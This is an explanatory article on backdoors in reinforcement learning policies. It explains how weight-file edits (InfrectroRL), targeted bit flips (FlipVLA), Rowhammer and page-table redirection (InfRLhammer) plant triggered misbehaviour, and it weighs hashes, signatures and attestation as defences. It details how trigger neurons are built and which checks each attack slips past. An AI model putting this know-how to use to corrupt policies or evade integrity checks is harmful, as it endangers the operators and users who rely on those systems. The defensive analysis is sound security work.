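# Hardware and memory checks against backdoors in deep reinforcement learning policies

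## How a trained policy is stored in memory and what a backdoor changes

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network picks an action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to earn more reward. Researchers have applied the method to video games, self-driving cars, the control of fusion plasmas and the defence of computer networks. The trained network is stored as a long list of numbers. Anyone who can change a few of them, in the file or in the memory of the running machine, can change what the agent does, and a skilled attacker can make the agent behave differently only when it sees a chosen pattern. Hardware and memory checks look for the altered numbers directly, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. How well they work depends on where the numbers are stored, how the machine writes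 them as bits, and what the attacker needs from them.

The network that turns an observation into an action is the policy, and its adjustable numbers are its weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game of Pong. At each step t the policy π receives an observation sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

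J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, a paper on backdoors in game-playing agents, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) set γ to 0.99 for one group of Atari agents, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. For a finished policy, researchers usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, which in a game is the score.

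### An example network of 1.69 million numbers

The running example is the standard convolutional actor-critic network for Atari games. Its input is a stack of the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Three convolutional layers slide small filters over the images, and a fully connected layer condenses the result into 512 numbers. These numbers feed two output layers, the actor and the critic. The actor scores six possible actions, and the critic estimates the future return. Each layer has one weight per connection and one bias, an added constant, per output. Below, "weights" includes biases.

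| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 8 × 8 over 4 images | 8 × 8 × 4 × 32 + 32 | 8,224 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4 over 32 maps | 4 × 4 × 32 × 64 + 64 | 32,832 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3 over 64 maps | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected, 3,136 to 512 | 3,136 × 512 + 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Actor, 512 to 6 | 512 × 6 + 6 | 3,078 |
| Critic, 512 to 1 | 512 + 1 | 513 |
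| Total | | 1,687,719 |

The filters move in steps of 4, 2 and 1 pixels, which shrink the image side from 84 to 20, then 9, then 7. The last filter layer produces 64 maps of this size, which gives the figure of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136. At four bytes (32 bits) per number, the policy takes up 6,750,876 bytes, or about 6.75 MB. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes (4 kB). The policy fills about 1,648.2 pages, so it needs 1,649 if it starts on a page boundary.

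The fully connected layer accounts for 95% of the total. The actor fits into about three memory pages, but every action depends on it. The critic is used only during training, so flipping a bit in one of its 513 numbers would change the stored policy but not the deployed agent's behavior.

### Triggers, backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour of a policy that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the observation. Vyas and Caron's paper writes a triggered observation as

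s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

where s is the clean observation, m is a mask of zeros and ones, Δ holds the trigger's pixel values and ∘ multiplies position by position. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays; where it is 1 the trigger replaces it. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels, the default size in the hardware attack of Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets the mask to 1 at four of an image's 7,056 positions.

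Vyas defines a successful backdoor by three conditions on return. Here R(π, E) is the return of policy π in environment E, π\* is the clean policy, π_b is the backdoored policy, and Ẽ is the environment with the trigger.

- |R(π\*, E) − R(π_b, E)| < ε₁: without the trigger, the two policies score almost the same.
- R(π\*, E) − R(π_b, Ẽ) is as large as the attacker can make it.
- |R(π\*, E) − R(π\*, Ẽ)| < ε₂: the trigger hardly affects the clean policy.

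The last condition separates a backdoor from a pattern that would confuse any agent, though the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. In Pong, Vyas saw performance drop by roughly 7% once the trigger grew beyond 8 × 8 pixels, and suspects that the patch was hiding the agent's paddle. An attack that confuses an unmodified policy with a doctored image falls outside the definition, and a check on the weights cannot detect it because the weights have not changed.

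Researchers report backdoors with three percentages. Clean data accuracy (CDA) is the policy's return without the trigger relative to that of the clean policy. Attack effectiveness rate (AER) is the average fall in return when the trigger appears. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of actions in triggered episodes that match the attacker's choice. A high CDA means the backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary use, and a high AER means it does a lot of damage. (One table caption in Vyas calls a lower AER better, which contradicts the definition in the same thesis.)

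For an image classifier, ASR captures most of an attack's effect, because each picture is a separate case. In an episode, each action changes what the agent sees next, and one wrong move at a bad moment can lose the game. Vyas and colleagues measured both ASR and the drop in return over 150 episodes per game. In Space Invaders, TrojanentRL, an attack through a corrupted training component, produced the attacker's action only 23.46% of the time, not much above the 17% expected from random choice among six actions, yet return fell by 77.89%. InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a finished policy, produced the chosen action every time but reduced return slightly less, by 73.41%. The choice of action also matters. Vyas and colleagues found that an attack on the same game was somewhat weaker when the forced action was to do nothing.

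Return is therefore the better measure of harm, but a percentage drop in return is ambiguous unless the floor is stated. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 21 to 0 is a 100% drop if the floor is 0 and a 50% drop if it is −21.

### From the file to the processor

A trained policy usually comes as a compressed package of weights and metadata. A program unpacks it into the computer's main memory, which consists of DRAM chips. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the policy, the program also copies the weights into the GPU's own DRAM. For each decision, the processor fetches weights over a bus into small memories on the chip and multiplies them with the observation. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that the DRAM and the bus can be open to attack even when the processor is secure. Someone with physical access can flip bits in DRAM with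 lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or tap the bus and alter data in transit. Attackers without physical access can flip bits remotely by running software on the same machine.

Several copies of the policy exist at once: the file, the copy in main memory, perhaps one on the GPU, and fragments in the on-chip caches. Each can change while the others stay correct. A perfect match on the file an hour ago does not show that the GPU's copy is correct now. Reloading from a good file overwrites a flipped bit in DRAM.

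Caches can delay the effect of a DRAM bit flip on a small policy. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite access delays of roughly 20 and 100 nanoseconds for the two levels of cache on one GPU, against 300 for its DRAM. If a GPU has enough cache, a 6.75 MB network may stay largely in it between decisions, and a flip in DRAM would then take effect only when the processor next fetched the affected data from there. A large language model would get much less of this protection.

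Some GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the processor's own package. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses treat HBM as trusted because it has no exposed bus to tap. This assumption seems too strong when attackers share the machine. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which one generation of HBM showed bit flips after about 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row.

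### Memory rows and Rowhammer

DRAM holds each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. A row holds 1 to 2 kB in the memory of the NVIDIA A6000, the GPU that Lin and colleagues attacked, so the example policy would fill roughly 3,300 to 6,600 rows. To read even one byte, the memory controller activates the whole row and copies it into a buffer; activating another row in the same bank closes the first. Because charge leaks, the controller also refreshes every row many times a second.

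Rowhammer, first disclosed in 2014, exploits this arrangement. Each activation of a row slightly disturbs the cells in adjacent rows, and enough activations in quick succession drain a cell until its bit flips. *JENGA* (2026), a paper on Rowhammer countermeasures in real-time systems, defines the disturbance threshold as the largest number of activations within one refresh interval that causes no flips. The attacker must exceed this threshold before the next refresh restores the charge. Thresholds have fallen as cells have shrunk. Lin and colleagues cite 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. They measured a refresh period of 22 milliseconds on the A6000. At about 45 nanoseconds between activations of a bank, about 490,000 activations fit in that period, close to the maximum of 500,000 that they give.

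An attacker can flip only some bits, because only a minority of memory cells are vulnerable. The campaign on the A6000, with the card's error correction switched off, yielded eight flips across four banks. The attacker therefore first looks for vulnerable cells in memory allocated to them, then tries to get the victim's data stored there. Newer memory also automatically refreshes rows next to heavily accessed ones, but several attacks have defeated this defence by spreading their accesses over many rows.

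### Page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory locations through a page table. With 4 kB pages, the last 12 bits of an address give the position inside the page, and the remaining bits select a table entry. The entry contains a frame number, which gives the page's location in physical memory. The example policy needs 1,649 entries, each covering 1,024 weights of 32 bits.

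One flipped bit in a frame number makes the processor read the wrong page. If the bit stands for 8, that page is eight frames, or 32 kB, from the right one, and the processor uses the 1,024 numbers stored there as weights. The original weights remain intact. Vyas simulates a backdoor of this kind, in which the wrong page holds other weights of the same policy. On real hardware, *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that page-table tampering by Rowhammer on NVIDIA GPUs gave attackers read and write access to all GPU memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two similar attacks, one on the last-level page table and the other on the directory above it.

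A defender's check can detect the substituted page if it reads memory through the same page table as the policy, because it then reads the same weights the policy uses. A check that reads the original physical location finds the correct weights and raises no alarm.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The damage from a flip inside a weight depends on the number format and on the position of the bit. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and a scale factor turns its steps into real values. The top bit carries the sign and counts for −128, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps. A floating-point number works more like scientific notation: one bit for the sign, a group for the exponent and the rest for the digits. The exponent has 8 bits in the 32-bit format and 5 in the 16-bit format. Here is a weight of 0.02 after one flip, with a scale of 0.004 per step for the integer:

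| Format | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer (stored as 5) | lowest | 0.016 (stored as 4) |
| 8-bit integer (stored as 5) | sign | −0.492 (stored as −123) |
| 32-bit float | sign | −0.02 |
| 32-bit float | lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| 32-bit float | highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 16-bit float | highest exponent bit | about 1,311 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in absolute value, and nearly all weights in a typical network are that small. Flipping this bit multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶ in the 16-bit format and by 2¹²⁸ in the 32-bit format. Lin and colleagues cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80% with a single flip of this kind in 16-bit weights. They did not test reinforcement learning policies.

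Such a flip wrecks a network's performance on ordinary inputs, and in a policy it would probably show up quickly as a collapse in return. A backdoor must leave ordinary play unchanged, which is possible because a weight has no effect while the number it multiplies is zero. Vyas and colleagues build InfrectroRL around a neuron that stays near zero on clean screens and becomes active when the trigger appears.

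### Checksums, hashes, MACs and error-correcting codes

The defences repeatedly use four kinds of short value. Someone computes the value while they trust the weights and stores it as the reference value, and the machine compares later readings with it. A match shows only that the data have not changed, so a policy that already contained a backdoor when the reference value was computed will pass.

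A checksum catches most accidental changes with little overhead, but an attacker can construct different weights with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash makes this infeasible, so it also detects deliberate changes, provided the attacker cannot replace the stored hash. A message authentication code (MAC) also depends on a secret key, so an attacker who can overwrite both the weights and the stored code still cannot compute a valid code for new weights. An error-correcting code (ECC) adds enough extra bits to locate and repair a small number of bit flips in each block of memory. If more bits flip, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit.

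## How tampering with memory puts a backdoor into a clean policy

A policy trained without a backdoor can still acquire one. An attacker can edit the weight file before the operator loads it (InfrectroRL), flip bits in the loaded weights (FlipVLA), or leave the weights unchanged but alter the page table so that the processor reads the wrong ones (InfRLhammer). These published attacks all target systems that choose actions. InfrectroRL needs no hardware fault. The other two would need one, but their published results come from software experiments, so most of the evidence about attacks on real memory comes from image classifiers.

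### InfrectroRL: an edited weight file

Vyas and colleagues assume that the attacker obtains a trained policy, changes some of its weights and redistributes it, for example through a public model repository under a name similar to the original. The attacker must know the architecture and the weights but needs no training data, and the edit takes minutes on a GPU. They attacked Atari agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

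The edit creates a path through the network, with one neuron in each layer. The attacker sets the first neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger, so the rest of the screen has no influence on it. Its output is

q(s) = max(0, Σₙ wₙsₙ + b)

where n runs over the trigger's pixels, wₙ are the remaining weights, sₙ are pixel values between 0 and 1, and b is the bias. The trigger Δ is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere, which gives the sum its highest possible value. The attacker picks b so that this highest value is a small positive number λ. Any other pixel values lower the sum:

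Σₙ wₙsₙ + b = λ − Σₙ |wₙ(sₙ − Δₙ)|

The neuron therefore outputs exactly zero unless the screen matches the trigger very closely. With four white pixels, four weights of 1 and λ = 0.1 (the value Vyas used), the bias is −3.9. Four pixels at 97% of full brightness give 3.88 − 3.9 = −0.02, so the neuron stays off.

Each later neuron on the path multiplies the signal. The factor was 12 in Vyas's experiments, so in the example Atari network, a signal of 0.1 would grow to 1.2, then 14.4, then 172.8 at the fully connected layer. Edited actor weights turn the amplified signal into a high score for the attacker's action and low scores for the other actions.

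Vyas and colleagues do not count the weights they changed, but the layer sizes of the example network give an upper estimate. One filter in each of the three convolutional layers has 257, 513 and 577 parameters, respectively. One neuron in the fully connected layer adds 3,137, and its connections to the six actions add 6. The total is 4,490 parameters, or 0.27% of the policy. In the usual storage order, these parameters occupy fewer than 20 of the policy's 1,649 memory pages.

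Across six games, the edited policies took the attacker's action in at least 99.25% of triggered steps, and the trigger cut return by 73% to 100%. Accuracy on clean data was 100% in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but 94.36% in Beam Rider, 87.25% in Seaquest and 85.21% in Qbert. An operator with a good record of past scores might notice the difference in Seaquest and Qbert.

Vyas and colleagues also derive a limit on the clean loss. While the path is silent, the backdoored policy earns the same expected return as a pruned copy of the original, π_p, from which the path's neurons are missing. The gap between the original and the pruned copy satisfies

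|J(π) − J(π_p)| ≤ 2r_max [ γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ)) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward, δ limits how far the two policies' state transitions can differ in one step, B grows with the size of the removed weights, and σ is the spread of the policy's random actions. Removing small weights therefore changes the return only slightly. The bound is loose, though. At γ = 0.99 the first term alone is 19,800 × δ × r_max. With rewards between 0 and r_max, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 100 × r_max, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.005. The proof also applies only to small fully connected networks with continuous actions, not to the convolutional Atari agents in the experiments.

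In this attack, the altered numbers are in the file before the operator loads it, and every copy of the file contains them. A memory check exposes the edit if it compares the file's hash with the original author's, but misses it if the reference value was computed from the edited file. Two defences that retrain suspect agents failed to remove the backdoor.

In the thesis, the basic edit worked less well in some games, including Breakout, so Vyas added a step that sets the path's weights to zero whenever the trigger is absent. In practice, an attacker would need code running alongside the agent to watch each observation and rewrite the weights. The policy in memory would then switch between two states, both different from the original.

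### FlipVLA: 68 flipped bits

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts backdoors into two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, by flipping 68 bits in their weights. The main trigger is a physical red mug in the camera's view. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded robot actions, not from reward, so the results are not about reinforcement learning, but they do concern networks that control a machine over many steps.

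The attack uses two fully connected layers with a function called GELU between them. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. For example, 4.5 stays at about 4.5, while −5 becomes about −0.0000014. Zhao and colleagues pick one output channel of the first layer and flip 60 bits in the weights that feed it. They choose the flips so that the channel should output at least 4.5 for image patches that show the mug and at most −5 for everything else. Eight more flips, all in a single weight of the second layer, amplify what passes through GELU enough to disturb the robot's movements. The 68 flips change at most 61 weights in models that have billions.

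The tests used four suites of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot-learning benchmark. Before the attack, the models completed 75.5% to 97.18% of tasks with the mug in view; afterwards, they completed 0% to 9.86%. Success on clean scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and success on scenes with other added objects fell by at most 6 points.

Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates of 90.22% to 100%, but they define the term differently from the Atari papers. They take the relative fall in task success under the trigger and multiply it by the relative success that remains on clean scenes. For OpenVLA-OFT on the spatial tasks this gives

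(97.18 − 9.86)/97.18 × 98.00/97.60 = 90.22%

The number is thus closer to an attack effectiveness rate than to a share of actions.

The choice of bits matters far more than their number. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 random bits as a control, OpenVLA-OFT failed every task with or without the mug, a failure any test run would reveal. With well-chosen bits, 30 flips in the first layer instead of 60 were enough to push success under the trigger below 10%, though they also lowered success somewhat in scenes with other objects. With mugs of other colours, success ranged from 65% to 99% and was lowest for orange, the colour closest to red.

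Could Rowhammer produce these flips? Zhao and colleagues cite it as a possible means but report no attack on physical memory. In OpenVLA-OFT, the chosen channel has 8,704 weights of 16 bits. In the usual storage order they fill five or six memory pages, so each page would need about ten exact flips. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, calculated how unlikely far smaller demands are. If a page has S bits, of which n can flip, the chance that at least one of N pages can flip k chosen positions is about

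p ≈ 1 − [1 − (n/S) × ((n − 1)/(S − 1)) × … × ((n − k + 1)/(S − k + 1))]ᴺ

For 128 MB of older DDR3 memory, they used n = 34 and S = N = 32,768. With these values, one chosen bit is almost certain to be available, but the chance falls to 3% for two bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. An attacker could improve the odds by searching only among bits that can flip on the target machine. Zhao and colleagues did not apply that restriction, so their 68 flips show how little has to change in the weights but do not establish what an attacker could do to a particular robot.

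The flipped bits stay in memory whether or not the mug is in view, so comparing memory with a trusted copy finds them at any time. A monitor of the network's internal signals would have to cover the right positions. The disturbance starts in the image features, but after the first block of the language model it travels almost entirely through the positions that hold the text instruction. When Zhao and colleagues restored the original values at those positions, 2.1% of the deviation in the robot's actions remained.

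### InfRLhammer: intact weights, wrong addresses

InfRLhammer, the thesis attack on the page table, makes a policy read the wrong blocks of its own weights without changing any of the weights. Vyas simulated it on pretrained PPO agents in four Atari games. The simulation divides the policy into blocks of, for instance, 128 weights, gives each block an address, and then alters some of the addresses.

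To choose the blocks, Vyas ranks them by their influence on a loss with two parts:

L = CE(π(s), y) + CE(π(s̃), yₜ)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the stated action. Minimising the two parts therefore favours the normal action y on a clean observation s and the attacker's action yₜ on the triggered observation s̃. For each selected block, the method calculates an ideal replacement and uses the existing block closest to it in direction. It also adjusts the trigger's pixels during this process. Vyas lets the optimisation determine how many blocks to redirect.

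| Game | CDA | AER | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 91.02% | 92.86% | 68.70% |
| Breakout | 99.20% | 98.08% | 41.62% |
| Qbert | 79.49% | 77.47% | 64.80% |
| Space Invaders | 82.40% | 91.08% | 76.90% |

The agents lost 77% to 98% of their return under the trigger, according to the thesis's definition of AER. When discussing these results, however, Vyas treats a high AER as a sign of stealth, meaning normal behaviour without the trigger. The attack looks weaker on CDA, which does measure stealth, with clean return falling by 9% in Pong, 18% in Space Invaders and 21% in Qbert. TrojDRL and BadRL, two attacks that poison training, also kept less than 80% of clean return in Qbert, so the game itself may account for part of the drop there.

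The thesis also claims that InfRLhammer outperforms TrojDRL, but some of its numbers look wrong. It gives TrojDRL an AER of 3.13% in Breakout, 5.35% in Qbert and 32.63% in Space Invaders. The paper by Vyas and colleagues gives 53.13%, 75.35% and 72.63%, although its other TrojDRL figures for these games match the thesis. At least one of the two tables probably contains copying errors. With the paper's values, InfRLhammer's lead is much smaller and nearly disappears in Qbert.

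Real page tables would make the attack harder than the simulation suggests. An ordinary 4 kB page holds eight times as many weights as a block in the thesis, and GPUs often use even larger pages. Swapping larger pieces leaves less room to preserve normal play. The attacker would also have fewer replacements to choose from. If the example policy's 1,649 pages lay in consecutive frames, 11 bits would be enough to number them, so flipping one bit could redirect a table entry to at most 11 of the other pages. Two pages picked at random typically differ in five or six bits, and the attacker would have to be able to flip all of them in the right table entry.

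Timing is another difficulty. Some passages of the thesis place the redirection at the moment the trigger appears, while others describe a modified policy that also has to handle clean screens. In *ROBBIN*, a study of Rowhammer backdoors in image classifiers, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 500 refresh cycles per page for reproducible flips, or 32 seconds at the usual 64 milliseconds per cycle. An Atari agent acting on every fourth frame makes about 480 decisions in that time. An attacker flipping bits in real memory would therefore almost certainly have to finish before the trigger appears, which gives a periodic check a chance to find the changes.

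Such a check needs to read through the altered addresses and compare each block with the reference value for its position. Every block is a genuine part of the policy, so a check that tests only for that will pass.

### From 84 flips to one in image classifiers

Bit-flip backdoors have a longer history in image classifiers, and the number of flips they need has fallen sharply. For ResNet-20, a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, Roy and colleagues report 84 flips for TBT (2020) and 12 for ProFlip (2021). Both attacks assume that any bit can flip. Tol and colleagues needed 10 flips out of 2.2 million bits, and OneFlip (2025) needs only one. The drop to one is partly due to the number format. The first three attacks work on 8-bit integer weights, whereas OneFlip works on 32-bit floating-point weights, where flipping a single exponent bit can change the value greatly.

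Tol and colleagues say the attack in *Don't Knock* was the first backdoor of this kind carried out from start to finish on real hardware. They allowed only one bit flip per memory page because of their probability estimate. They report over 89% accuracy on clean images and 92% attack success in the abstract, but 91% and 94% in the introduction.

These counts include only the flips the attacker wants. Hammering also flips other vulnerable cells in the same page, and Roy and colleagues measured the effect of these extra flips on three DDR4 memory modules. They compared the earlier attacks with their own, which accounts for the extra flips from the start and places the weights where the combined effect of all the flips is best for the attacker. The results below are for VGG-16, a larger classifier, also on CIFAR-10.

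| | SK Hynix module | Micron module | Samsung module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with vulnerable bits | 7.1% | 36.7% | 60.9% |
| Don't Knock, 8-bit: total flips | 539 | 3,409 | 3,341 |
| ROBBIN, 8-bit: total flips | 201 | 391 | 434 |
| OneFlip, 32-bit: clean accuracy | 75.2% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| OneFlip, 32-bit: attack success | 77.3% | 85.6% | 70.1% |

The unmodified 32-bit network classified 93.34% of clean images correctly. An attack designed around one flip lowered that accuracy by between 18 and 41 percentage points, far too much to stay hidden. ROBBIN kept clean accuracy above 85% and attack success above 90% on the same network and modules, but it used hundreds of flips. A backdoor that works reliably on real memory is therefore likely to change many more bits than the headline counts suggest, which gives a check on the weights more changes to detect.

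Part of ROBBIN's success comes from the trigger rather than the bit flips. When Roy and colleagues kept the ResNet-20 weights out of vulnerable pages on the Micron module, attack success fell from 95% to 62% for 8-bit weights and from 90% to 49% for 32-bit weights. These lower rates match the trigger's success rates on an unmodified network. The trigger is a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image. Under the definition Vyas uses for policies, the trigger should hardly affect a clean network, so the backdoor accounts only for the additional 33 or 41 percentage points.

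The method used in this experiment can also serve as a defence, and it suits small policies. It restored clean accuracy to 91% in both formats. It can waste a lot of memory when the model is large, since up to 61% of pages were vulnerable, but the example policy needs only 1,649 pages, and even the Samsung module had about 100,000 clean pages among those tested. The operator would need a complete map of the vulnerable pages and an operating system that lets a program choose its physical memory.

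Nobody appears to have used Rowhammer on real memory to plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy, and the classifier results apply only partly to policies. ROBBIN lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy by about five points with 8-bit weights. A policy that changed 5% of its decisions would choose a different action about 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. Many of those changes might be harmless, but a few could lose points in a game such as Pong, so an attacker may have to be more careful with a policy than with a classifier.

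Reloading the policy removes the bit flips, so a check has to read the copy in use. An investigator who restarts the agent before examining it will find a clean policy.

### What attacks on GPU memory have achieved

Tol, Roy and their colleagues ran their hardware experiments on ordinary main memory, but many policies run on GPUs. Published attacks on GPUs have damaged accuracy and gained control of the system, but apparently none has yet inserted a backdoor.

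*GPUHammer* (Lin et al., 2025) ruined image classifiers with single bit flips, but these reduced accuracy on all inputs and so did not create a backdoor. A backdoor requires flipping particular bits in particular weights, and the eight flips found in that study offer little choice. By contrast, the least vulnerable main-memory module in Roy and colleagues' tests had 18,637 pages with at least one vulnerable bit.

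Three attacks published in 2026, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, instead corrupt the tables that the GPU uses to translate addresses. Flips in these tables can let an attacker read and write the rest of GPU memory, as in *GPUBreach*, so the attacker doesn't need a flip to happen to land on a useful bit in the weights.

An attacker with that access could, in principle, write all 4,490 numbers of an edit like InfrectroRL's directly into the loaded policy. The policy file would remain clean, so its hash would match at every load. A check of the copy in GPU memory would find the altered weights, unless the attacker also overwrote a reference value stored in the same memory.

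## Checking the weights at load and trusting the reference value

An operator can catch a tampered policy file before the agent takes its first action by comparing the file's hash with the one that the original trainer signed. The comparison takes little compute and fails if even one bit has changed. But if the policy already contained a backdoor when the trainer signed the hash, the file will still match, and the check won't stop the agent from running.

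### From the trainer's signature to the first action

Suppose a laboratory trains the example Atari policy and an operator elsewhere wants to run it. A complete check has five steps.

1. The laboratory runs the finished file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value, and signs that value with a private key.
2. The operator's device downloads the file and uses the laboratory's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.
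3. The device hashes the file itself and compares the two values. If any of the file's 54 million bits has changed, they differ.
4. A security chip or a protected part of the processor records the hash and signs a statement of what it recorded. This is attestation. The statement includes a random number that the verifier has just sent, so an attacker cannot replay an old one.
5. The verifier, usually a server the operator controls, compares the statement with a list of approved hashes. If it finds a match, it allows the policy to run, for instance by releasing a key that decrypts the weights.

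The hardware in step 4 never overwrites its record. It combines each new hash h with the old record r:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Malicious software that loads later can add to the record but cannot remove what is already in it.

Hashing a policy of this size takes little time. A processor core that hashes 500 MB per second, a modest rate, needs 13.5 milliseconds for 6.75 MB, about a fifth of the 67 milliseconds the Atari agent takes per decision.

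PyTorch's traditional file format can run code when a program opens it, so the device should verify the signature before unpacking the file. It should also hash the copy it is about to use, because an attacker with access to the disk could swap the file between the check and the load. The signature should also cover the stored averages that many agents use to rescale their observations, because changing them alters the policy's input even if the weights stay the same.

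### Whose signature it is

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public service that ties each signature to an e-mail address or an automated build job and records it in a public log. A laboratory can search the log for signatures someone else made in its name.

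InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a finished policy file, fails step 3 if the signature must come from the original trainer, because the attacker cannot sign the new hash with the trainer's key. However, the attacker can sign it with their own key, so a copy uploaded under a similar name could still carry a valid signature. The device therefore needs to know in advance whose signature to accept. An account name is not enough, as Vyas and colleagues show with AIJacking, a real weakness on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that let attackers exploit renamed accounts.

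If nobody signed the policy, the operator can still hash the file on arrival, but that reference value exposes only later changes.

### Fingerprints and trusted hardware

An early design for attesting neural networks grew out of a commercial worry. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepAttest*, wanted to let device makers block unlicensed networks on their hardware. Instead of hashing the weights, they hid a fingerprint in them. The maker trains the finished network a little further with an extra penalty:

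L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f, Xw)

L₀ is the ordinary training loss. The vector w holds the weights of a marked layer, averaged over the layer's outputs, X is a secret matrix of random numbers, and f is the device's fingerprint. MSE is the mean squared error, and γ, which was 0.1 in the tests, sets the strength of the penalty. When the network loads, the device copies the marked weights into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot read or alter. There it computes Xw, extracts 31 bits, and blocks the network if any bit is wrong.

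Chen and colleagues tested four image classifiers and marked 10% to 13% of each one's weights. Checking once every 100 images added an average delay of 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a GPU. They simulated the GPU because none with a trusted environment was available.

A fingerprint tolerates small changes, so it is a poor defence against InfrectroRL. DeepAttest marks whole layers, so covering 10% of the example policy would mean marking the fully connected layer, where each average is taken over 512 neurons. InfrectroRL rewrites one of those neurons. The largest new weight, 12, shifts an average by 12/512, or about 0.023, and after multiplication by the random matrix, the score behind each bit shifts by roughly the same amount. In an intact network, the score for a 1 is close to 1, and the threshold in the experiments was 0.85. The edited policy would therefore probably pass, but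 a hash of the same weights would reveal the change.

Chen and colleagues found that running the whole network inside the trusted environment slowed it by an average factor of 12.34 on the Intel processor and 8.75 on the simulated GPU. One reason was that the Intel environment had 128 MB of protected memory, less than the 189 MB of a large classifier such as ResNet-101, so the processor had to reload weights for each new input. The example policy would fit easily, so its slowdown would probably be smaller.

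GPUs with trusted environments have since reached the market, starting with NVIDIA's H100. Such a GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, but not on the policy. Software in a protected virtual machine on the main processor has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU over an encrypted link, and the operator needs a second report, from the main processor, to trust that software. The example policy's weights cross the link once, and each decision then requires sending about 28 kB of screen images. For a small policy, the fixed overhead of each transfer is therefore likely to matter more than the amount of data.

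None of these load-time checks detects a change made after loading, such as FlipVLA's bit flips or InfRLhammer's page-table redirection. If the Atari agent is checked only at load and runs for a day, it makes about 1.3 million decisions without another check. DeepAttest repeats its check when the operating system reports a modified memory page or when a secure timer fires. Rowhammer flips bits without writing to the victim's page, so the operating system would normally not report a modification, and only the timer would trigger a new check.

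### Backdoors older than the signature

To conclude that a policy is clean, an operator needs to know that its weights match the reference and that the reference itself is clean. Hashes, signatures and attestation establish only that the weights match, and a stronger hash or better hardware does not help show that the reference is clean.

Most published backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning happen before anyone would sign the policy. In TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, the attacker interferes with training so that the agent earns extra reward for taking a chosen action when the trigger appears. TrojDRL and BadRL change the data while an episode is running, and SleeperNets rewrites episodes after they finish. In all three, the agent learns the backdoor during training, so the trainer computes the hash from weights that already contain it.

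TrojanentRL corrupts the rollout buffer, the library component that stores recent experience until the next update. Every policy trained with that component acquires the backdoor, even if the trainer is honest. Vyas trained agents for 20 million steps at a poisoning rate of 0.0003, or about 6,000 altered steps. In Pong, the resulting agent kept its full return without the trigger and lost all of it with the trigger. A laboratory that unknowingly used the corrupted buffer would see a normal score and sign the backdoored policy.

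| Attack | When the weights or addresses change | Result at load with the trainer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets | During training | Passes |
| TrojanentRL | During training, through a library | Passes |
| InfrectroRL | Between signing and loading | Fails |
| FlipVLA, InfRLhammer | After loading | Passes |

### Signed records of training

A defender of signatures could reply that the trainer should sign a record of how the policy was trained as well as the final weights. Software developers already do something similar under SLSA, a supply-chain security framework that Vyas and colleagues use to organise their threat model. For a policy, the record would contain hashes of the training code, libraries, environment, settings and final weights.

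Such a record works well against substituted components. In the torchtriton incident, the installer gave a malicious package precedence over a genuine PyTorch dependency. A record of the genuine package's hash would have revealed the substitution. A similar record would expose TrojanentRL if the corrupted buffer were swapped in for the genuine one.

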